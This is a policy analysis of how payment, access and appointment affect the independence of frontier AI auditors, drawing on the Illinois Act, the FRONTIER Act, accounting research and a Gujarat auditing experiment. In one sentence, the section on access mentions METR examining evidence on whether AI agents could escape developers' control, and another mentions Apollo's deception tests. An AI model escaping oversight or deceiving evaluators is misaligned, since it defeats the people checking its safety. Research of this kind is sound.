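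### Who counts as competent

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act requires no particular qualification, and the audit clause does not assign any official to approve auditors in advance. A general audit firm that had used a few specialist contractors could plausibly qualify. Readers can partly check an auditor's competence because the report must list the people who worked on the audit and describe their methods.

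The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. AI auditing has no agreed counterpart, so for now the auditor will have considerable freedom to decide what the phrase means.

An applicant for an IVO licence would face a closer check. It would have to submit a plan covering its proposed tests, its staff's technical qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could form expert panels to advise on the decision. An IVO could subcontract specialist work, but it would remain responsible for the result, and the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

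The rules also differ in what happens if there are too few qualified people. Illinois's audit clause makes no exception, so a developer must hire somebody even if nobody available is very good. The FRONTIER Act's duty to use an IVO would begin a year after the government first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so it would never begin if no applicant qualified. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for independent outside evaluators but lets a developer proceed without one if it searched early and found nobody suitably qualified.

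The Illinois approach could produce weak audits that look official, and the FRONTIER Act could cause a long delay. The European allowance openly accounts for the shortage, but the developer runs the search and benefits if it fails. Under the FRONTIER Act, a government official would at least decide whether a competent IVO exists.

### Consulting and changing sides

Illinois has no express ban on consulting for an audit client, so a firm could help a developer write its framework and later audit compliance with it. The auditor would have to report its procedures for managing conflicts of interest, which might reveal the arrangement. But the Act requires the report to list actual conflicts only for the people involved, so a conflict of the firm as a whole could go unmentioned.

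In both the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER compliance audit, an auditor that finds a material departure from the rules must also explain it in its report and include any recommendations for improvement. This advice is useful to the developer and seems harmless when it is general. But the more detailed it is, the more the auditor will be reviewing its own recommendations in the next audit.

An IVO would be more involved in the developer's work, because it would recommend corrective action, receive the developer's written response within 14 days, and give an opinion on that response within another seven. At the next assessment, at most six months later, it would judge safeguards it had helped to shape. The bill partly offsets the temptation to defend a poor recommendation, because an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe and the action it recommended was inadequate.

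No US text in the table sets a waiting period for someone who moves between a developer and its auditor. The Illinois Act requires the audit report to disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit" but does not define a conflict. A careful auditor would surely disclose that its lead tester left the developer three months ago, but another could omit this by arguing that the past job is relevant experience and not a conflict.

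The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is much broader than independence from one client. The Commerce Department would define the phrase by regulation. If it excluded everyone who had recently worked for any AI developer, many of the people best able to do the job would be ineligible. A definition that covered only current employment and ownership would add little to the ordinary rules on independence from clients.

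### Who receives the findings

In Illinois, the auditor delivers its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

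State officials who ask the developer for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through investigations. But the audit clause does not require the auditor to send anything to the state, and it provides no official channel for an auditor who thinks the developer has used a redaction to hide a serious finding.

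Developers may also restrict how auditors take notes, copy documents or remove them from the premises. These limits are reasonable for material that could help someone steal a model, but they may leave the auditor with little evidence of its own, which would make it hard for anyone to check the quality of the audit later.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has the same restrictions, but the developer must give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The IVO assessment goes further:

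- The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- It must describe any material limit on its access, and its lead assessor must certify that the report omits nothing material.
- Federal or participating state officials can challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary must rule on it within 30 days.
- The IVO must file a new report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.
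- If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model.

Simultaneous delivery prevents the developer from editing the final report before the government sees it, but the developer can still ask for changes to a draft because the bill has no rule about drafts. OpenAI and Anthropic have sought control over evaluators' reports, so a good contract would require the auditor to keep every draft and record who asked for each change.

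### Losing a licence

The IVO licence is the only provision in the table that would put auditors under a regulator of their own. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and make them report their sources of funding. The bill also lists findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
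- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change had compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It had failed to meet its legal duties.
- A model it verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.

An IVO could avoid revocation over an unsafe model by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored it. This is the bill's best answer to an IVO's incentive to go easy on a client so that the client renews its contract. An IVO that softened its report to keep one client would risk losing all of them if the model later failed. But the threat depends on someone discovering the failure, and on the government being willing to close an IVO when developers may have few others to use.

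Lawsuits would add little to the threat. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic losses, except those for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal duties and the regulations could not be liable. A company that suffered $2 billion of property damage could not sue the IVO. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do such risky work, but it would largely remove the pressure that financial auditors face from investors, who have sued them many times.

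Fines fall mainly on developers. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the audit done (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that hires a poor auditor still meets the audit requirement unless the state can show that the auditor lacked the independence or competence that Illinois law requires.

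### The gaps beside the 2002 reforms

The 2002 reforms had gaps, but they were more specific about auditors than anything yet written for AI. The 2002 law requires a listed company's independent directors to appoint its auditor, and neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act's sections on audits and IVOs include such a requirement. The Illinois audit clause also lacks the 2002 law's limits on consulting for audit clients, long service and staff moves between auditor and client, so an auditor could keep the same client and the same lead tester indefinitely.

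The FRONTIER Act also provides for less oversight. It would let the government order repeat assessments, but it does not require regular inspections of IVOs like those the PCAOB makes of audit firms. The fees it would charge developers are for running a register of developers, so supervising IVOs would need other funding. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. These reports could expose capture, but the provision would not give the office power to correct it.

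The FRONTIER Act could still produce strict rules. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest, and the department could include consulting bans, rotation and waiting periods. But those protections would depend on an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, and a later official could loosen them through the same rule-making process. Only Congress can repeal the same protections in the 2002 law, because it wrote them into the statute.

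## Recognising how payment and access put pressure on an auditor

An auditor can depend on its client even when their contract complies with the Illinois rule against fees tied to audit results. The auditor may have spent heavily on learning the developer's systems and need several more years of fees to recover the money. An evaluator that charges nothing may need the developer's permission to test its next model. These kinds of dependence can arise without a bribe or a threat, and an outsider can look for them.

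### The cheap first audit

Auditors sometimes charge less for a first audit than it costs them, which accountants call low-balling. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained why this can make sense for an auditor, and Simunic and Stein set out the steps of the argument. An auditor's costs fall as it learns how a company works. When a company changes auditors, rival firms bid for the job, and each will give up some of its future savings to win. The winner loses money in the first year and recovers it through later fees that exceed the costs it would save by dropping the client. This later surplus, called a quasi-rent, comes from that one relationship, so the auditor loses it if the client leaves.

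Suppose an auditor bids $6 million for a developer's first audit, which costs the auditor $10 million (costs here include a normal profit). In each of the next four years the fee is $8 million and the cost is $7 million, so the auditor takes until the end of the fifth year to recover its initial $4 million loss. The developer could save $2 million in fees by giving the second audit to a new auditor that bids $6 million, but it would spend more than that on briefing the new auditor. These figures, and those below, are invented and ignore interest.

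Competition has left the auditor with no excess profit over the five years, but from the end of the first year the developer can take $4 million away from it. The auditor cannot recover its first-year loss by being strict or lenient, so a rational auditor would ignore that loss and consider the future surplus it could still lose.

Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. A steep learning curve seems likely in frontier AI, because a new auditor must learn the developer's training systems, logs and security arrangements before it can test much. Some of that knowledge will go out of date quickly, which would shrink the incumbent's quasi-rent.

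### When silence pays

An auditor that finds a serious breach can compare what it would lose by reporting with what it risks by staying silent. Silence pays when:

extra chance of losing the client by reporting × future surplus from that client > chance of discovery × (penalty + surplus lost from other clients)

In the example, suppose the developer has a 10% chance of changing auditors after a clean report and a 60% chance after a critical one. Reporting the breach then costs the auditor an expected $2 million, half of the $4 million in future surplus from this client. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the breach will come to light. The auditor would then pay a $6 million penalty and lose all its other clients, each also worth $4 million in future surplus.

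| Number of clients | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $0.3 million | 33% |
| 6 | $2 million | $1.3 million | 7.7% |
| 20 | $2 million | $4.1 million | 2.4% |

Staying silent pays for an auditor with one client but not for an auditor with twenty. DeAngelo treats the surplus from other clients as a "collateral bond" that a firm forfeits if it cheats, so she expected large audit firms to be more independent. Arruñada (2000) likewise argues in *Audit Quality* that diversified fee income is the main private incentive for good auditing. But only six companies signed the White House accord, and on these figures an auditor with all six as clients would still gain by staying silent.

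The bond also depends on the other clients valuing independence. The calculation assumes that they would leave an auditor caught hiding a breach, because its opinion would no longer be worth buying. Developers that mainly want a lenient auditor might stay, and might even leave if the auditor issued a critical report about another developer. If each of the other nineteen clients had a 10% chance of leaving for that reason, reporting would cost the larger auditor $9.6 million, more than twice the expected cost of silence.

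An audit firm's interests can also differ from those of the person who signs the report. A partner in the twenty-client firm may spend all year on one developer and may lose status or pay if that developer leaves, while the firm bears most of the risk to the other nineteen accounts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) make this point in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They describe the research on firm size as inconclusive, but cite evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report.

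An outsider can estimate some of these quantities. The most useful figures to request are the share of the audit firm's income that comes from the developer, the same share for the responsible office or partner, and the first-year fee compared with the hours worked. A very low first-year fee is a reason to ask how the auditor expects to recover the money, though it isn't proof of a problem.

### Bias that nobody chooses

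The calculation describes an auditor who knows about the breach and decides whether to report it. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that deliberate collusion was rare. They thought auditors' own interests usually distorted how they read the evidence, so an honest auditor could reach a convenient conclusion and believe it.

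They relied partly on experiments with an imaginary lawsuit. Loewenstein and other researchers gave participants the same depositions, police reports and medical reports about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They assigned each person to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side and asked them to predict what a judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than the defendants. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor having them write an essay for the other side made a measurable difference. After the researchers explained the bias, participants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence.

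*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) came closer to real auditing than those experiments, which involved no auditing. The researchers recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor considering the company. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

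A difference of eight percentage points is notable because the pressure was so slight. The participants had no real client, no fee at stake and no one to face afterwards. They also had reason to be on guard, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". Even so, the auditors who imagined working for the company rejected its accounting 71% of the time. The experiment supports the view that auditors lean towards a client in doubtful cases, but it falls well short of showing that independence is impossible.

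Two further experiments investigated the cause. In each, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company and an agent advising each of them. The agents first gave their clients a valuation, then gave the experimenter a private one. They earned an extra $3 if the private valuation was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million.

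In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. The researchers paid some agents a fixed $9, some according to the sale price, and some a small fee with the chance of future business from the client. The method of payment did not significantly change the private valuations.

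The other experiment paid every agent $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents again gave higher estimates than the buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who had chatted with their clients were not significantly more biased than agents who had never met them. Of all the agents, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' estimates, but only 25% were.

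These experiments don't show that money is harmless. Each divided 56 agents among six conditions, and about nine people per condition is too few to detect a modest effect. The agents also began as open partisans, whereas an auditor is supposed to be neutral from the start. The results do suggest that a fixed fee, or a donor's money in place of a fee, won't by itself make someone neutral if they think of the developer as the party they work for.

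AI audits leave plenty of room for this kind of bias because auditors must often decide, without a settled standard, whether a test was thorough enough or a safeguard "adequate". Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that an auditor could accept a borderline practice one year, accept a slightly worse one the next year to stay consistent, and eventually have its own mistakes to hide. They offer this as a hypothesis about Andersen and Enron, without direct evidence. An AI audit's organisers could still guard against it cheaply by having a second reviewer read the evidence before seeing the previous year's conclusions.

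### Whether reputation and lawsuits are enough

Many accountants argue that a firm has too much to lose from a scandal to favour its clients. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) tested this in the local offices of the largest US audit firms, where one client can matter a great deal. Measured by the sales of the companies audited, the average client accounted for about 8% of its office's business, but no client accounted for as much as 0.2% of a whole firm's business.

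Reynolds and Francis examined the 1996 accounts of 6,747 companies. Of the 2,439 that were making losses or running down their cash, 224 had received a formal warning from their auditors that they might not survive the next year. Audit offices were more likely to give that warning to their most important clients, and also seemed to allow those clients less freedom in accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors' concern for their reputation outweighed their dependence on fees.

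Francis held a professorship named after KPMG and sent the draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission during its debate over a consulting ban, but the kind of warning they studied is a bigger limitation. If a company collapses a few months after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor missed something. Because the chance of discovery is high, the silence calculation predicts that auditors will be careful. A developer that skips a safety test may go years without a visible accident, so the auditor's reputation is at less risk.

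Lawsuits have a similar weakness. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubted that a distant and uncertain penalty could offset a client's immediate displeasure. They noted that Congress had reduced the threat in 1995 by generally limiting a careless auditor's liability to its own share of investors' losses. Before then, the auditor could have owed the whole amount. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed verifiers would go further.

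In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein told the SEC that neither training nor stronger sanctions could deter unconscious bias. They believed that only removing the conflict of interest would work.

King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, disputed this with an experiment on 44 pairs of university students. One student in each pair played a manager who chose how much of an investor's money to steal. The other played an auditor who had to guess the amount and might later have to pay damages for undetected theft. When managers could send reassuring messages and behave well in the early rounds, auditors trusted them more than they should have, and managers stole more.

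King then assigned some of the auditors to a group. They met during the instructions and learned that whoever ran up the highest damages would be identified to the rest. This neutralised the extra trust, although the financial incentives had not changed. Each version of the game had only eleven pairs, and students competing for an afternoon are very different from a professional firm. But the result is evidence against the claim that only removing the conflict can help.

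An AI auditor should make its testers answer to colleagues who will see their mistakes. It should also protect those colleagues from the client, which Andersen failed to do for Carl Bass.

### Dependence on access

An evaluator that refuses all fees can still lose access to the models it tests. Only OpenAI can let an outsider test OpenAI's unreleased models, so an evaluator that loses permission cannot get the same access elsewhere. An accounting firm that loses a client can at least give its staff other work. Access also attracts donors and researchers, so losing it could eventually cost the evaluator money. When an unpaid evaluator decides whether to stay silent, it weighs future access in place of future surplus.

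Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant private access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether the developer could have ended the arrangement after a bad finding.

METR shows how access can both help an auditor and put pressure on it. It says that developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as an example. Several developers provided it even when METR was not evaluating their models. That candour is useful, but it would be more useful to know how much the free access would have cost.

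In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and examine unpublished evidence about whether AI agents could escape the companies' control. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the deep access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

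The access that gives a developer some hold over METR also made METR's conclusion stronger. Letting companies withhold evidence is better than letting them rewrite conclusions, but it makes it harder for readers to check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Apollo Research faces the same pressure over access however it is funded, because its tests for deception are most useful before a model's release.

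Someone drawing up an access agreement can reduce the pressure by settling a few matters before testing starts:

- The developer cannot end access early because of a finding.
- Access covers a fixed period or a fixed number of future models, so that the evaluator does not have to ask again after each report.
- The evaluator may publish its conclusion, and say that evidence is missing, even if the developer withholds that evidence.
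- The report lists free computing, early models and other benefits with their approximate value.

These terms cannot remove the evaluator's hope of a further agreement, because only a right of access that the developer does not control would do that.

### Who funds the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and other research. With a budget of that size, METR does not need fees from developers. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

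METR says on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes's post describes a looser rule, under which METR would accept money from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR appears to have tightened the policy, so anyone relying on its independence for a piece of work should check which rule applied at the time.

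AVERI, the non-profit institute Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes frontier AI audits and works on standards for them, but does not intend to carry them out. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Its funders included the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI. An insurer gains if customers come to expect audits, so this money is more likely to make AVERI overstate the need for auditing than to make it lenient towards developers.

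Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The list, *Funders*, includes a $22.7 million grant made in October 2026 by Coefficient Giving, which also supports AVERI. An evaluator with one very large donor has its own quasi-rent, the future funding it could lose, so it may be reluctant to publish work that the donor would dislike. Having several donors giving similar amounts would be safer.

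A test's funding can also compromise confidence in its results, as it did with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for its development, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, when OpenAI announced a striking score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying.

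Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement sooner. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu later acknowledged that this was a mistake and said the group should have bargained harder for openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch held back a separate set for its own checks and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The case also differs from a safety audit because FrontierMath measures mathematical ability. But outsiders had judged the benchmark without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it would test, had paid for it and could see most of the answers. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, outsiders could have waited for results on the separate set. An AI auditor should refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funders, and should require a written ban on training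 with test material.

### Donors who own part of a developer

An auditor that takes no money from a developer may still be influenced by a donor who holds shares in that developer, since a harsh audit could reduce the donor's wealth. The auditor might worry about disappointing the donor, or might come to share the donor's outlook.

AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they are not executives. These donors may well own shares in those companies, although Kahn's report does not establish that any particular donor does. Brundage told Kahn that the donors wanted more accountability, which is plausible, and some of them probably know where the problems are. METR's ban on gifts from current employees is easier for an outsider to trust because nobody has to judge a donor's motives. Auditors need separate rules for shares owned by their own staff.

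*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay by itbb, traces connections between AI safety donors, evaluators and Anthropic. It names an early Anthropic investor as the main funder of SaferAI, a group that grades developers' safety practices. It also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's grade three times, which is some evidence that the group does not defer to the company. But the essay gives the same figure, $336 million, for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2017 and for its grants to all causes since 2011. At least one of those descriptions must be wrong, so the essay is more useful as a source of claims to check than as evidence of anyone's holdings.

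Checking a claim that a donor has a stake in a developer requires finding the original investment announcement, company filing or donor's statement, then establishing whether the donor still owns the shares. An investor who bought shares in 2021 may since have sold them or given them away. The auditor can save others this work by asking each major donor about current holdings in the developers it assesses and publishing the answers with its report.

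## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

Disclosing a donor's shares or negotiating a careful access agreement still leaves the developer to hire the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would also let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as public companies do. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the bill partly by noting, correctly, that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, though they do hire the firm that decides.

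Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor are separate powers, and someone other than the developer could hold either. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, including insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Under every arrangement, someone gains from a lenient audit, and the harm from any danger it misses usually falls on others.

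| Who chooses the auditor | Who gains from leniency | Who bears the cost of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of the developer's board | Shareholders and directors, who avoid delays and bad publicity | Shareholders up to the value of the company, then the public |
| A pooled fund | The developers that contribute to it | The public; the fund loses only its reputation |
| A regulator, by lot | The developer, and officials who want a quiet life | The public; officials may lose their jobs |
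| An insurer | The insurer, for as long as no claim arrives | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the public |
| Government staff do the audit | Politicians who want their country's AI companies to win | The public; ministers take the blame |

### A committee of the board

A developer can let its independent directors appoint the auditor without waiting for a new law. The managers whose release decisions are being audited then no longer choose the auditor. Under the White House accord, a board committee will receive the auditor's reports, and it could take over the auditor's contract at its first meeting.

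The weakness of having the board's audit committee appoint the auditor is that directors answer to shareholders, who profit from an early release and can lose no more than their investment if a model causes a catastrophe. The committee may also be passive, as Enron's was despite its members' qualifications.

If a committee wants outsiders to believe its auditor, it can give up some of its own discretion. It could appoint the auditor for three years at a fixed fee, pay each year's fee in advance into an account held by a neutral party, and promise to publish its reasons if it dismisses the firm early. It could also name several acceptable firms and let an outside body pick one at random. The developer would still pay the auditor but would have much less to offer in return for a favorable report.

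### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large listed American companies pay for their financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

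The sums are small for companies of this size. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose six developers spend $300 billion a year between them and a thorough audit of each costs $20 million, or $120 million in all. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work adds $24 million, and administration adds $6 million. The fund would need $150 million, which is 0.05% of the developers' spending.

| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Levy at 0.05% | Cost of its audit, including re-checks and administration |
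|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| B | $80 billion | $40 million | $25 million |
| C | $50 billion | $25 million | $25 million |
| D | $30 billion | $15 million | $25 million |
| E | $20 billion | $10 million | $25 million |
| F | $20 billion | $10 million | $25 million |

Developer A pays twice what its own audit costs, so it may well resent the arrangement. If contributions are voluntary, A can threaten to leave. The fund would then lose $50 million of income but save only $25 million, and the other five developers would have to pay a quarter more to cover the difference. An assessor that knows this faces much the same pressure when auditing A as one that A hires directly. A compulsory levy, like the one that finances the PCAOB, removes the threat.

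Control of the fund matters as much as the money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being assessed, to convene the founders and provide the initial funding. They also want industry to have a say in who qualifies as an assessor. Developers compete with one another, but they share an interest in undemanding audits, and if they dominate the fund, they could use its larger budget to pay for lenient ones. Developers can reasonably comment on an assessor's security and technical competence, but they should have no vote on which assessor audits which company.

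### Drawing auditors by lot in Gujarat

The best evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a certified private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported the readings to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and a firm caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees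 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the plants in the new system, the researchers changed several things:

- They drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
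- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

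Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. For soot and dust, the auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit at 73% of plants, but the re-checks found only 19% in that band. The auditors presumably thought a reading just inside the limit was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

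The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for soot and dust when only 14% belonged there. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them by lot than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

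Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, gives this as a fall of 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator mainly reserved closures and power cuts for plants far above the limits, so moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest report. The average also depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping those readings reduces the effect by nearly half, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real.

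### Why the experiment cannot credit random assignment alone

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from drawing auditors by lot, from central payment or from the re-checks.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who faced no re-checks could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, an audit firm known for leniency would keep winning work despite the re-checks. An auditor assigned at random would still have to guess the measurements if the fee were too low to cover taking them.

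The evidence on individual parts is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The bonus is the most likely cause, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so something else might have changed that month. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise re-check. A government that copied only the lottery would have no experimental result to rely on.

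The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was too bad to be a fair comparison, and that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. This doesn't undermine the result, but a similar reform of AI audits would probably remove less dishonesty, because nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results on anything like this scale.

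Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor at random and the plant pays a fixed price, so the audited company funds the audit without choosing the auditor. India's national Environment Audit Rules also call for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

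### Six developers instead of 473 plants

Assigning auditors at random works less well when there are few of them. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, each developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same firm again the next year, or one in two if a conflict of interest rules out one of the others. A developer could also stay on good terms with all three. A regulator would struggle to spot a lenient auditor from its results, because the suspicious cluster of readings in Gujarat was visible only across a large number of plants.

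Re-checking is also harder in AI audits. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit, but teams judging whether a safeguard is "adequate" may disagree in good faith. If pay depended on agreement, auditors would learn to predict the re-checker's opinion. But some parts of an AI audit are more like a pollution reading. A second team can rerun a dangerous-capability test, count the accounts with access to the model weights, or confirm from the logs that a promised test took place before release. Tying auditors' pay to accuracy makes sense only for those parts.

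A new auditor of a frontier developer also has far more to learn than an auditor visiting a dye works for a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must invest in understanding the client. A regulator could therefore choose a firm at random for a term of perhaps three years and set the fee after agreeing the scope of the work. The firm would also need a legal right of access, since a developer that dislikes the choice could otherwise delay every request.

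The FRONTIER Act contains one piece of this package, the power to order repeat assessments. This power could work as a system of re-checks if officials used it routinely and at random. If they used it only after a scandal, an auditor would have little reason to expect a re-check in an ordinary year.

### Credit ratings and a stalled reform

Credit ratings offer a second test, in a market that looks more like AI because a few large firms dominate it. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The issuer (the company or bank selling the debt) usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from mortgages that later collapsed.

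Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the bias. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and an agency that investors pay. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. The difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but the results of both agree with those from Gujarat.

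Having investors pay can also create a conflict of interest, because an investor who already holds a bond may dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does. The nearest equivalent for AI would be payment by large business customers, which Brundage and colleagues also mention as an option. A bank that has built its customer service on one developer's model might not welcome a report that would require it to stop using the model.

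After the financial crisis, Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, known as the Franken amendment, required the SEC to study whether a public body or self-regulatory organisation could assign agencies to rate structured finance products, such as mortgage securities. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC then had to set up such a system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better.

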